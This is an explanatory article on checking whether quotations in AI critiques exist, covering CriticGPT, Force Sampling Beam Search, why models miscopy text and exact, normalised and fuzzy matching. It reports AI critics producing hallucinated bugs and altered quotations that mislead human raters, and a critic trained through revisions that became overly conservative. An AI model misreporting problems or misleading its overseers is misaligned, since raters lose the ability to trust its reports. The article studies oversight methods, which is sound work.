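# Checking that the quotations in AI critiques exist

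## How quotations in AI critiques go wrong

A critique is a written list of problems that a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, reports in a piece of text or code. It contains one or more comments, each of which makes one criticism and usually includes a quotation from the source text. For a critique, the source text is the work under review, which is often another model's output. The quoted span is the stretch of source text that the quotation is supposed to reproduce.

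In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic called CriticGPT to review computer code by quoting passages and commenting on them. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had AI reviewers do much the same for papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The reviewers made a claim about a weakness, then quoted passages from the paper or its code and commented on what each passage showed. Some of the quotations in critiques are wrong, and some accurate quotations come with comments that are wrong.

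### Why raters read critiques

Developers train chatbots partly by paying people to score their answers, then training the model to give the kind of answer that scores well. If a rater overlooks a bug in an answer, the model is rewarded for an answer that contains it.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested whether model-written critiques could help people find flaws, reasoning that verifying a bug is easier than finding one. They asked people to list the flaws in short summaries of longer passages, and showed some of them eight critiques from a model. The assisted group listed about 50% more flaws. When the writer of a summary had planted a hard-to-spot flaw, assisted readers caught it 45% of the time, compared with 27% for readers working alone. Assisted readers edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted and kept the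 model's wording in the rest.

A typical critique from that project is a sentence without a quotation, such as "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." A rater has to go back through the story to check it. A quotation makes checking faster because it shows the rater where to look and puts the disputed words next to the criticism.

The closest measurement of that benefit comes from fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini, and focused on 280 sentences on which an AI fact-checker had low confidence. Unassisted raters were right 69.3% of the time, while raters who saw the fact-checker's search results and verbatim quotations from web pages were right 73.3% of the time. When raters also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts, the overall gain disappeared,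 because they did better where the verdict was right and worse where it was wrong. In a later round with more practised raters, the quotations made no measurable difference.

The result applies only partly to critiques. Those quotations came from outside sources rather than from the sentence under review, and the interface guaranteed that they were genuine. A critique also always adds a judgement to the quotation, and these raters relied too heavily on judgements combined with supporting material. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, raises the same worry about critiques: a rater who receives the answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports similar deference on 122 low-confidence items, where people who saw a model's outputs adopted its wrong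 answers more often than not.

### Five faults in one small program

Suppose a critic receives these two Python functions. Their one real bug is in the last line, which skips the first value when finding the smallest.

```python
def average(values):
    if not values:
        return None
    total = sum(values)
    return total / len(values)

def spread(values):
    if not values:
        return None
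    return max(values) - min(values[1:])
```

A fabricated quotation has no counterpart in the source text. An altered quotation changes the wording or symbols of a real passage. A misattached comment quotes one passage accurately but is about another. The table gives an invented example of each, along with two faults that can occur even when the quotation is exact.

| Fault | Quotation | Comment | What is wrong |
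|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated quotation | `except ZeroDivisionError: pass` | "This hides the error." | The program has no such line |
| Altered quotation | `max(values) - min(values)` | "This skips the first value." | The quotation has lost `[1:]` |
| Unclear place | `return None` | "This should raise an error instead." | The line occurs in both functions |
| Misattached comment | `total = sum(values)` | "The search for the minimum skips a value." | The bug is real but lies in `spread` |
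| False criticism | `return total / len(values)` | "This crashes on an empty list." | The function has already returned by then |

The altered quotation is the awkward case for a rater because the comment is true, but anyone who checks it against the quoted version will find nothing wrong and may dismiss a real bug. In a false criticism, the quotation is accurate but the problem does not exist. McAleese and colleagues call this a hallucinated bug.

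Wholly invented quotations may be less common than altered ones. *TenetBench* (2026) tests whether models' answers respect professional codes of ethics, using an AI judge that must quote a fragment of the answer for each violation it reports. Of 1,343 such fragments, about 62% appeared verbatim in the answer. Another 288 differed only because the judge had dropped formatting symbols, and 133 were shortened or reordered. Only 85 (6%) were missing from the answer altogether. These figures come from one judge on one task, but they show how much a count of "fake quotations" depends on which changes the checker accepts.

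### Existence, attachment and truth

A quotation in an AI critique raises three separate questions: whether the quoted words exist in the source text, whether they are the passage the comment is about, and whether the comment is true.

A computer can check whether a quotation exists by searching the source text for a matching string. People can disagree about how much difference in spacing or punctuation to allow, but once they have fixed a rule, applying it takes no understanding of the content.

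String comparison can only partly establish which passage a comment is attached to. A search can locate quoted words that occur once, but if they occur twice, as `return None` does, it can't determine which occurrence is meant. Even when the words occur only once, the comment may not be about them, so somebody has to read both the comment and the passage to decide.

Checking whether a critique is true takes judgement, or sometimes a test run if it is about code. In a case reported by Kim and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed a paper on future air quality in China. It quoted a sentence on how the authors calculated pollution levels and objected that they had not corrected a known bias in the climate models. The expert who checked the review answered that the paper describes such a correction, including the equation, at lines 489 to 496. Nobody disputed the quotation, but no quotation could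 have established the objection, because a quoted passage shows what a text contains and the objection was about something the paper supposedly lacked. Of 260 remarks by experts on the weaknesses of AI reviewers, 37 concerned this kind of error.

A quotation can also be genuine but not enough to establish the claim it is meant to support. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) found that verbatim quotations fully supported between 33.8% and 79.0% of models' clinical claims, depending on the model. In a notice to their raters, Jain and colleagues rightly explained that the quoted text was certain to come from the web page but might still be "untrustworthy, insufficient, or irrelevant".

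A model's assurance that it has checked a quotation is unreliable. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) gave models legal passages whose citations pointed to the wrong page. One passage quoted the words "construe the contract language most strongly against the drafter" and cited pages of a dissent that does not deal with that rule. In roughly two-thirds of the cases where models wrongly accepted a citation, they also asserted that the page "expressly states" or "directly supports" the point. Where a passage quoted its authority, searching the cited page for the quoted words would have exposed the error.

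### Why a model misquotes a text it has in front of it

A language model receives the source text as input, then writes a quotation from it the way it writes everything else, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing at each step a likely continuation of what came before. It has no equivalent of a text editor's copy command, which duplicates the characters between two positions in a file. Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026) observe in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* that generative models "have no explicit mechanism to refer to their input". To indicate a passage, the model has to write it out again, and nothing in this process guarantees that the copy matches the original.

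Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, measured where the versions part. At every step the model gives each token v in its vocabulary a score, o[v]. If x is the token that comes next in the source, the margin in its favour is

Δ = o[x] − max o[v], taken over all v other than x.

A model that always picks the top-scoring token copies correctly as long as the margin Δ stays above zero. Δ is far above zero for most tokens, and errors cluster where it is small. In one case, a model copying a random key wrote "Ipv" where the source had "IPv" because the margin had dipped just below zero at that point; it copied the characters on either side correctly. Models also sometimes end quotations in the wrong place. One model asked for a laboratory procedure stopped after the first sentence, and in other cases models continued past where the passage should have ended.

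A single wrong token makes a quotation inexact. If a model got each token right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, it would reproduce a 200-token passage without a mistake only about 82% of the time. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) explains that training minimises the average error per token, which does not ensure that any whole passage is correct, and that later tuning for helpful, concise answers may favour restructuring text over repeating it. Models also tend to correct typos and capitalisation as they copy, which is particularly unhelpful in a critique because the comment may be about the typo.

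Newer and larger models also have this problem. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest of three commercial-scale models that Zhang and colleagues tested, returned the requested contract clauses exactly in 56% of cases. The 44% failure rate probably overstates copying errors, since it also includes cases where the model chose the wrong clause or broke the required format.

Models copy less accurately when the source is repetitive. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*. A model can find the next token to copy by position or by context. Copying by position means looking up the fortieth token of the original to write the fortieth token of the copy. This is always correct, but the model has to keep track of distances that change with the length of the text. Copying by context means finding where the last few tokens written occur in the original and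 copying what follows. This is easier to learn, but it fails when the same few tokens occur in several places. Their experiments suggest that models use a mixture of the two. The researchers made strings by repeating a short block and then corrupting some of the symbols, and all three models they tested copied less accurately when more of the repetition survived. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) also found that leading models that copied random strings accurately failed on repetitive ones. When given 300 identical characters to copy, versions of Qwen3.5 wrote too many, wrote too few or returned nothing.

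These strings are artificial. A critique usually quotes a line or two of ordinary prose or code, which has much more distinctive context, so slips should be rarer there. But code does repeat itself. In the program above, the lines `if not values:` and `return None` appear together twice, with different lines after them. If a model quoting `average` matches only on those two lines, it could continue with the last line of `spread`. The resulting quotation would not appear anywhere in the program, even though both of its parts do.

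### Citing from memory

Everything so far assumes that the model has the source text in its input and that the checker has a copy. A model that cites a court decision from memory has no text to copy, so it produces a reference that fits the patterns of its training data. Such references are wrong far more often. *LegalCiteBench* (2026) tested 21 models and found that even the best scored near zero at producing legal citations, though scores were substantially higher for auditing or verifying citations supplied in the question.

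When the source text is at hand, a failed search for the exact words is conclusive because the whole text can be searched. But when a model cites a work from memory, a failed search may only mean that the searcher looked in the wrong place. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) therefore gives its AI judge up to three web searches per citation and three possible verdicts: real, fabricated or unverifiable. The judge may answer "fabricated" only if it has positive evidence that the work does not exist or is a different work from the one cited.

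A single critique can call for both kinds of check. Kim and colleagues reproduce an AI review of a paper on simulating molecules. The review quotes the manuscript, the authors' code, and the online documentation of SciPy, a Python library. A checker that has the submission can check the quotations from the manuscript and code immediately, but it has to fetch the right version of the documentation before it can check the SciPy quotation.

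## CriticGPT: comments that must begin with a quotation

OpenAI built CriticGPT, a model in the GPT-4 family, in 2024 to help the contractors who score ChatGPT's answers find mistakes in code that ChatGPT wrote. It receives a question and an answer, and attaches its comments to quotations from the answer, which McAleese and colleagues call highlights.

In the paper's main example, a user asks for a Python function that opens files only inside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's solution works out the full path of the requested file and checks whether it starts with `/safedir`. CriticGPT quotes the line containing `startswith(absolute_safe_dir)` and objects that a user could get around the check by giving another directory a similar name. The objection is correct, since a file in `/safedir_old` would pass. A rater who sees the line and the objection together can confirm this in seconds.

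### An earlier experiment with quotations

Two years before, Saunders and colleagues, also at OpenAI, had trained models to critique summaries by imitating critiques written by people. They also experimented with quotations, requiring contractors who criticised a summary as inaccurate or incoherent to highlight the faulty words in it. When contractors criticised a summary for leaving something out, they highlighted the relevant part of the original text, because an omission leaves no words in the summary to mark.

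The researchers then retrained their model to supply quotations with its critiques, and raters who clicked on a critique saw the quoted words highlighted. The raters found no more flaws than before, but saved a little under a minute. A much cruder method, in which a program highlighted the longest run of characters shared by the critique and the text, saved almost as much time. Most of the benefit therefore came from showing raters where to look, which didn't require the model to quote anything.

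Some samples from this project contain altered quotations. One summary described a message as "tone deaf" because of its emphasis on "triumph over the darkness". A critique copied the whole sentence correctly but then recommended replacing "tone dead", which the summary doesn't contain. Another critique objected to the connotations of "triumph over darkness", omitting "the". Raters marked the first critique unhelpful and the second helpful. That seems reasonable, since the omission doesn't affect the second critique's objection, but a character-by-character search would have rejected both altered quotations.

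### Training on planted bugs

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the rating-based method OpenAI also used for ChatGPT. A reward model learns to predict the raters' scores, and the critic learns to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

The method works badly if the raters can't tell good critiques from bad ones. A contractor comparing four critiques of unfamiliar code may not know whether the code contains a serious bug, or which critique found it. For most of the training data, OpenAI therefore had contractors plant the bugs. A contractor edited one of ChatGPT's answers to introduce a subtle error and wrote an explanation of it, as if reporting it in a code review. Contractors could test their bugs on an existing critic, and OpenAI asked them to use bugs that it missed at least once in three attempts. The same contractor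 then compared three model-written critiques with their own explanation. Raters agreed with each other more often about whether a critique had caught a known bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks.

The researchers tested the finished critic on planted bugs and on natural ones that contractors had already caught in ChatGPT's answers. On planted bugs, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. On natural bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques in 62.8% of comparisons, with a 69% confidence interval of 60.5% to 65.1%. The human critics were contractors who reported a median of five years' Python experience and typically spent about fifty minutes on a review. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that better human reviewers exist.

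OpenAI's public announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), also gives the rounded figure of 63%, but for a comparison with critiques by ChatGPT. Both versions are correct, because raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 62.7% of comparisons on the same kind of bug. Raters compared whole critiques, and could prefer one without having checked its quotations.

CriticGPT was also useful outside code. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless". Where it reported a problem, a second contractor who saw the critique gave the answer a substantially lower rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second contractors gave substantially lower ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers.

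### Force Sampling Beam Search

Reinforcement learning made the critic cautious. It made fewer false claims but also missed more problems, so McAleese and colleagues added a search procedure that produces longer critiques. They call it Force Sampling Beam Search, and it runs each time the critic reviews an answer:

1. Start an empty critique with the marker that opens a highlight. The model has to continue from that point, so it begins with a quotation. Sample four continuations (n = 4).
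2. Score the four critiques with the reward model and keep the best two (k = 2).
3. Strip the end-of-text token from each of the two, and delete the last paragraph if it has no highlight. This removes general closing remarks. Add the opening marker again, which forces a new comment, and sample four continuations of each critique.
4. Repeat the scoring, selection and sampling until there have been four rounds (d = 4).
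5. Take all the critiques from all the rounds and choose the one with the highest value of

reward score + LENGTH_MODIFIER × number of highlights.

The first round has one starting point and yields four critiques. Each of the three later rounds has two starting points and yields eight. The total is

n × [k × (d − 1) + 1] = 4 × [2 × 3 + 1] = 28.

LENGTH_MODIFIER sets how much each highlight adds to a critique's total score. Suppose one critique has two highlights and a reward score of 1.5, and another has five highlights and a reward score of 0.9 (invented numbers). The first critique scores higher with a modifier of 0.1, by 1.7 to 1.4, but the second scores higher with a modifier of 0.3, by 2.4 to 2.1. The researchers tried four settings, which produced critiques with an average of two, three, four and five highlights, and used the four-highlight setting for their standard version of CriticGPT.

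### After the opening marker

The search guarantees that the model opens a quotation, but the model then generates text as usual, so the quoted words may not match the answer. McAleese and colleagues describe the first step as forcing the model to select part of the answer, but the only constraint they specify is the marker that opens the quotation. Their published procedure doesn't check whether the quoted words appear in the answer, although a simple string match could have done this, and it doesn't restrict decoding to exact copies.

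The final selection doesn't check whether quotations are real. The formula counts highlights, so an invented line of code would earn the same length bonus as a real one. The reward model might have learned to penalise misquotations if contractors had marked them down, but the rating form didn't ask whether quotations were accurate. CriticGPT may have quoted very accurately, especially as the answers it reviewed were short, but McAleese and colleagues don't report how often it misquoted.

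The samples in the paper show each comment directly below the code it discusses, so a person or a program must have matched the quotations to the answer. The researchers don't explain how this worked or what happened to a quotation that matched nothing.

Requiring a quotation also makes some problems harder for the critic to report. If a program lacks a necessary check, there is no faulty line to quote, so the critic has to attach its comment to a nearby line. Saunders and colleagues could avoid this for summaries by highlighting a passage in the original text, but a request for code often has no equivalent passage. Once the search has added another opening marker, the model must also start another comment, even if it has no real problems left to report. The reward score is then the main safeguard against padding.

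### Hallucinated bugs

Contractors rated critiques on a form with seven-point scales. They judged whether a critique caught the known bug, whether it missed any severe problems, how concise it was and how good it was overall. They also judged whether it contained at least one nitpick and whether it contained at least one "FAKE PROBLEM", meaning a hallucinated bug.

The "FAKE PROBLEM" scale runs from "no" through "I'm unsure" to "yes", so it records how sure the rater was that a critique contained any false criticism, not how many it contained. It also doesn't measure misquotation. In the small program from the previous section, the false complaint about an empty list would count as a fake problem even though its quotation is exact, but the comment that left `[1:]` out of its quotation would not count, because the bug it reports is real.

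One of the paper's samples shows a false criticism of real code. A programmer in an earlier study by other researchers had written two functions, one to encrypt a message and one to decrypt it. CriticGPT made two specific comments:

| Code in the answer | CriticGPT's objection |
|---|---|
| `from Crypto.Cipher import AES` | The library prefers the name `Cryptodome`, and using `Crypto` risks a clash with an outdated library |
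| `c, _ = cipher.encrypt_and_digest(m)` | The code ignores the authentication tag, so nobody can verify that the message is intact |

The caption states that at least one of the comments is a hallucinated bug but does not identify which. The second objection is sound, because the tag exists to reveal tampering and the code discards it. The first is more likely to be the hallucination. The PyCryptodome library installs under the name `Crypto`, and `Cryptodome` belongs to a separate edition, although a clash is possible if the outdated library is also present. The import line is in the code and the comment is about it, so a rater would need to know the library, or look it up, to see what is wrong.

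Other samples contain less serious faults. In the file-opening example, CriticGPT correctly warns of a security problem, then complains that the function opens files only for reading. The researchers class this complaint as overstating the severity of an issue.

### Longer critiques and human help

Critiques that make more claims catch more bugs but also include more false or trivial complaints. McAleese and colleagues compare this to the trade-off between recall (the share of real problems that a critic finds) and precision (the share of its claims that are true). Raising LENGTH_MODIFIER moves CriticGPT towards recall. The researchers don't know which setting would produce the best training data for ChatGPT. To find out, they would have had to collect a separate set of ratings and train a model for each setting, which was too expensive.

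Having a person revise the critiques worked better. Contractors received CriticGPT's critique as a draft and could keep, delete or change its comments or add their own. They often kept or deleted comments, and less often edited or added them. These joint critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own, with fewer hallucinated bugs and nitpicks, and struck a better balance between comprehensiveness and false claims than the model achieved at any setting. Contractors working alone still made the fewest false claims, but they missed more bugs. Raters preferred the joint critiques to those of unaided contractors in 60.4% of comparisons.

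This arrangement relies on the contractor to notice false comments. OpenAI conceded in its announcement that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing hallucinated problems. In another experiment, contractors had twenty minutes to decide which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem was correct, without running the code. Critiques did not help them significantly, apparently because the critics couldn't find the bugs either.

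McAleese and colleagues list further limits. The programs were short, planted bugs differ from the mistakes models make naturally, and the rate of hallucinated bugs was still "quite high". The researchers also didn't study bugs spread across many lines, where a critic would have to quote several passages and explain how they interact.

### Critics after 2024

CriticGPT is now mainly a reference point. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a study of AI code auditing, credits it with testing critics on natural defects and showing that critics lose precision when they report more problems.

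Several later projects trained critics to write for other models. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) rewarded its critic when a second model used the critic's advice to produce a program that passed the tests. On a set of competition problems, the share of correct programs rose from 7.88% to 11.76% after one critique and 15.15% after three. Each critique contains an analysis, suggestions and a verdict, but the method as described doesn't require quotations, and the reward doesn't penalize a misquotation if the revised program works. *RefCritic* (2025) likewise rewards correct verdicts and useful revisions. These rewards don't depend on human raters, but they can have other problems. In preliminary experiments for *Critique-RL* (2025), a critic rewarded only through revisions became too conservative and encouraged the other model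 to leave its answers alone.

OpenAI itself replaced quotations with line numbers. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues describe a reviewer built into the company's Codex programming agent. Trębacz had also devised Force Sampling Beam Search. They write that CriticGPT shaped their methods but "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". The new reviewer can read a whole code repository and run programs, and its developers accept that it will miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. They want each comment to maximise

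P(correct) × C(saved) − C(human verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm),

where P is a probability and C a benefit or cost. Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. By October 2025 it was reviewing more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company.

The verification cost in that formula can be large even when the location is clear. Trębacz (2025), in a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, recalled several times when she thought a comment on her own code was wrong and found only after an hour's work that it was right.

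OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* (2025), a guide for programmers, shows the newer format. Each finding gives a file path with a first and last line number. The interface can display the code straight from the file, so the reader never sees invented or altered words. But a wrong line number is harder to detect than a miscopied quotation. A search for the miscopied quotation usually finds no match, whereas line 41 written in place of line 42 is still a valid line, and the comment appears in the wrong place. The guide's prompt includes a warning to the model that comments with incorrect line numbers "will be rejected", but the accompanying script posts the findings without testing whether the lines fit the comments.

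Knowing exactly which line a criticism refers to may also not help the reader judge whether it is true. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, gave AI reviewers code changes written by stronger AI agents. One change was meant to make a web framework reject values other than true and false, using the test `self.rhs not in (True, False)`. The line looks right, but Python treats the number 1 as equal to `True`, so 1 gets through. Giving reviewers an organised but unchecked list of evidence and possible omissions made them reject more bad changes, but also more good ones. In one set, GPT-4.1 rejected 91% of the defective changes and 86% of the acceptable ones. When reviewers instead saw the results of the projects' official tests, in 122 further cases, five of the six got better at both rejecting bad changes and accepting good ones, and two made no mistakes. Those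 tests are not available in ordinary use, and automatically generated substitutes worked much less well.

Some recent systems do check the quotation itself. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), a model checks human reviewers' criticisms against the papers they reviewed. The model must support any verdict that a criticism is refuted with a quotation of at least eight words, and a program downgrades the verdict if the quotation isn't in the paper. When the model upholds a complaint that something is missing, it has nothing to quote, so it must list at least three terms it searched for.

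*RightDiff* (2026) uses such a check in training. A teacher model writes examples that teach the reward model to compare two answers, and the researchers discard any example that reaches the wrong verdict or fails a verbatim-quotation check. In a later stage, an AI judge scores the trained model's criticisms and is told to give no credit for fabricated or unverifiable ones.

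## Exact, normalised and fuzzy matching, worked through on one critique

To check whether a quotation exists, a program needs a rule for what counts as a match. Exact matching passes a quotation only if it occurs character for character in the source text. Normalised matching applies the same test after removing chosen differences, such as capitalisation or extra spaces, from both texts. Fuzzy matching scores the quotation's similarity to the closest passage and passes it if the score is high enough. The same quotation can pass under one rule and fail under another, as the following invented program and critique show.

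```python
def withdraw(balance, amount):
    if amount < 0:
        raise ValueError('negative amount')
    if balance >= amount:
        return balance - amount
    return None

def withdraw_all(balance, amounts):
    for amount in amounts:
        balance = withdraw(balance, amount)
        if balance is None:
            return None
    return balance
```

The function `withdraw` subtracts an amount from a balance and returns what is left, or `None` if the balance is too small. `withdraw_all` makes several withdrawals in a row. A critic makes four comments:

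| | Quotation | Comment | Is the comment true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | `if balance > amount:` | "This refuses a withdrawal equal to the balance." | No. The code has `>=`, which allows it |
| B | `raise ValueError("negative amount")` | "`withdraw_all` doesn't catch this error, so one negative amount stops the whole series." | Yes, although the code has single quotation marks |
| C | `return None` | "One refused withdrawal throws away the balance left by the earlier ones." | Yes, but only of the `return None` in `withdraw_all` |
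| D | `log.write(card_number)` | "This stores card numbers in plain text." | No. The program keeps no log |

Ideally, a checker would pass B and C, show C at the right line, and stop A and D.

### Exact match

In Python, the whole test is `quotation in source`. C passes and the other three fail. A and D should fail, but a checker that deleted every failed comment would also delete B, a true criticism, because its quotation marks differ from those in the source.

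The same problem arises when language models edit code, because the model often has to quote the code it is replacing. Anthropic's *text editor tool*, which lets Claude change files, requires the old text to match exactly, including whitespace and indentation. This strictness makes sense because a mistaken match would overwrite the wrong code. A mistaken match in a critique only sends the reader to the wrong line, so a checker can be more lenient.

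Researchers also use exact copying as a measure of quality. In *CoTAR*, Berchansky, Fleischer and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 answer questions from a set of passages and mark which words it had taken from which passage. They counted a quotation as correct only if it was a direct copy from the passage GPT-4 credited, which is stricter than searching all the passages at once. GPT-4 scored 81%. The score rose to 90% when the model first listed the relevant quotations, and fell to 70% when it first summarised the passages in its own words. A critic that paraphrases code before quoting it may also misquote it more often.

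Some exact matches fail because of differences readers can't see. A file may end each line with two control characters where the critic writes one, or contain a non-breaking space that looks like an ordinary one. A critic that replies in JSON, a common data format, must put a backslash before each double quotation mark, and the checker must remove these backslashes before comparing. All these differences come from the file formats, not the critic, so the checker can safely remove them before any other check.

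### Normalised match

For a normalised match, the checker applies the same clean-up to the quotation and the source text, then searches for the quotation in the source. It also needs to record where each remaining character stood in the original source, so that it can highlight the right passage.

Every clean-up rule hides some difference between the texts. The rule is safe for any comment that doesn't depend on that difference.

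**Spacing.** The mildest rule treats any run of spaces and line breaks as one space. This helps when a critic quotes a sentence that the source breaks across two lines, but it isn't always enough. In one example from Semin and colleagues, the input contained the place name "Saint - Gaudens", with spaces around the hyphen, and the model wrote "Saint-Gaudens". Only a rule that deletes all spaces would match the two, and that rule would also match "now here" with "nowhere".

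In Python, indentation is part of the program's meaning. Suppose the critic quotes the end of `withdraw_all` like this:

```python
        if balance is None:
            return None
        return balance
```

The critic then complains that the function stops after the first withdrawal. That would be true of the quoted version, where `return balance` is inside the loop. In the real program, the line is indented less and runs only after the loop finishes. Collapsing spaces lets the quotation pass the check and hides the critic's mistake.

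Zubiaga, in *assistant edit tool*, describes a better rule for code. If an exact match fails, the tool accepts different indentation as long as every line is shifted by the same amount. A quotation passes if the critic moved the whole block to the left margin. The quotation above fails because only its third line has moved.

Ignoring capital letters is usually harmless in prose, but it treats "US" and "us" as the same word. In Python, `ValueError` is a built-in error, while `valueerror` is an undefined name. If a critic misquoted line 3 in lower case and reported the undefined name as a bug, a checker that ignored case would confirm the quotation.

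**Unicode variants.** Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, sometimes has two ways to write the same letter. For example, "é" can be one character or an "e" followed by a separate accent. The Unicode Consortium's *Normalization* FAQ recommends a conversion called NFC for general text. NFC gives both versions of "é" the same form, and almost any checker can safely use it.

A stronger conversion, NFKC, also removes formatting differences. It turns superscripts into ordinary digits, so "10⁹" becomes "109". If a critic quoted a population of 10⁹ as "109" and complained that the figure was far too small, the quotation would still pass the check. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text".

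Neither conversion changes curly quotation marks into straight ones or alters plain English letters, digits or keyboard symbols, so the four quotations in the critique stay the same.

**Punctuation.** B passes only if the matcher treats single and double quotation marks as equal. In Python this is safe for nearly every comment, because `'negative amount'` and `"negative amount"` are the same string. The rule is unsafe in C, where single quotation marks enclose a character and double ones a string. Even in Python, it could let through a false complaint that the programmer had mixed the two styles.

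A cruder rule strips all punctuation. It passes B, but it also reduces both the real line and quotation A to

if balance amount

and so passes A. The missing "=" is the whole of the false criticism, and the rule has deleted it from the evidence. Whether this happens can depend on a detail of the software. Python's built-in list of punctuation includes `<`, `=` and `>`, but Unicode classes them as mathematical symbols, so a rule that follows Unicode's categories would leave them in place and reject A. The same rule would still delete the minus sign in `balance - amount`, because programmers type it as a hyphen.

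**Ellipses.** People shorten quotations with three dots, and so do models. A checker can split the quotation at the dots and test whether the parts occur in the source text in the same order. But suppose the critic quotes

`if amount < 0: ... return None`

and complains that negative amounts give `None` instead of an error. Both parts are in `withdraw`, in that order, but the omitted words include the line that raises the error. A limit on the length of the gap would help only a little, since dropping a single "not" can reverse a sentence.

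It is safer to show the reader everything between the two ends. In a message to a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) mailing list, Benjamin Young describes a proposed web-link format that works this way. It gives the first and last words of a passage, with optional context on each side, and matches everything between them. A checker for Python should also try the quotation as written before splitting it at the dots, because three dots can be part of the code.

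The order of the rules also matters. A checker can try an exact match first and then relax one rule at a time, recording which rule produced the match. OpenAI's `apply_patch` tool, which models use to edit files, has a matcher of this kind. According to *Fix: handling weird unicode characters in apply_patch*, a change to its code, typographic dashes and quotation marks count as plain ones only in the last, most permissive attempt. Recording the rule is useful when checking a critique because a rater learns much more from "matches except for quotation marks" than from "verified".

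### Finding the closest passage

Fuzzy matching counts how many changes separate two strings, so it can handle differences that nobody thought of in advance, which normalisation cannot. The usual count is the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other.

The checker needs the smallest edit distance between quotation A and any passage of the program. Comparing the quotation with the whole program would be useless, because the quotation has 20 characters and the program has about 350, so nearly all the edits would be insertions of the rest of the program. The University of Helsinki's lecture notes, *Approximate String Matching*, give the standard method for finding this distance.

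Let P be the quotation, with m characters, and T the source text, with n characters. Let g(i, j) be the smallest number of edits that turns the first i characters of P into some passage of T ending at position j. Then

g(0, j) = 0 for every j from 0 to n

g(i, 0) = i for every i from 1 to m

g(i, j) = min{ g(i−1, j−1) + δ, g(i−1, j) + 1, g(i, j−1) + 1 }

where δ is 0 if character i of P is the same as character j of T, and 1 if it is different. The options inside the brackets correspond to the possible last steps. The first pairs the two characters, at no cost if they are equal. The second deletes a character of the quotation, and the third inserts a character from the source text.

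The first line of the recurrence makes this a search by setting the whole top row to zero, so a match can start anywhere in the source text and the characters before it don't count as edits. Taking the smallest value in the bottom row lets the match end anywhere too. In the ordinary edit distance, the top row is 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, so every skipped character counts as one edit.

The table applies the method to a fragment of A. The quotation is `e > a`, from the middle of `balance > amount`, and the source text is `ce >= a`. The symbol ␣ stands for a space.

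| | start | c | e | ␣ | > | = | ␣ | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| e | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ␣ | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| > | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| ␣ | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| a | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The smallest number in the bottom row is the 1 at the right end, so the closest passage ends at the final "a" and is one edit away. Tracing the steps back from there shows the edit. The spaces and letters match, the "=" is an insertion, and the path reaches the top row under "c", so the passage starts at "e".

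The work grows with m × n. For quotation B, with 35 characters, the table has about 12,000 cells, which a computer fills almost instantly. For long documents, the Helsinki notes describe a shortcut that abandons any alignment once it exceeds the permitted number of edits.

### Why a threshold gets A and B the wrong way round

Two edits matter more in a short quotation than in a long one, so checkers usually convert the distance d into a similarity score. One common definition is

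similarity = 1 − d / L,

where L is the length of the quotation or of the matched passage, whichever is longer.

For A, the quotation has 20 characters, the real line has 21, and the distance is 1, so the similarity is 1 − 1/21 = 95.2%. For B, both strings have 35 characters and both quotation marks have changed, so the distance is 2 and the similarity is 1 − 2/35 = 94.3%. A checker with a 95% threshold therefore accepts the alteration that creates a false criticism and rejects the one that makes no difference. A threshold of 94% accepts both, and 96% rejects both. No threshold can accept B and reject A, because A has the higher score.

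The same thing happens with other small alterations. All but the fourth source text in this table come from the program:

| Source text | Quotation | Edits | Similarity | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return balance - amount` | `return balance + amount` | 1 | 95.7% | Turns a withdrawal into a deposit |
| `if balance is None:` | `if balance is not None:` | 4 | 82.6% | Reverses the test |
| `if amount < 0:` | `if amount<0:` | 2 | 85.7% | None |
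| The payment was not approved | The payment was now approved | 1 | 96.4% | Reverses the sentence |

Edit distance counts character changes, and in code a single character can be an operator or a digit. Changing a limit from 1,000 to 7,000 takes one substitution. In prose, most of the letters in a sentence could change without affecting its meaning, but changing the letters in "not" would alter it.

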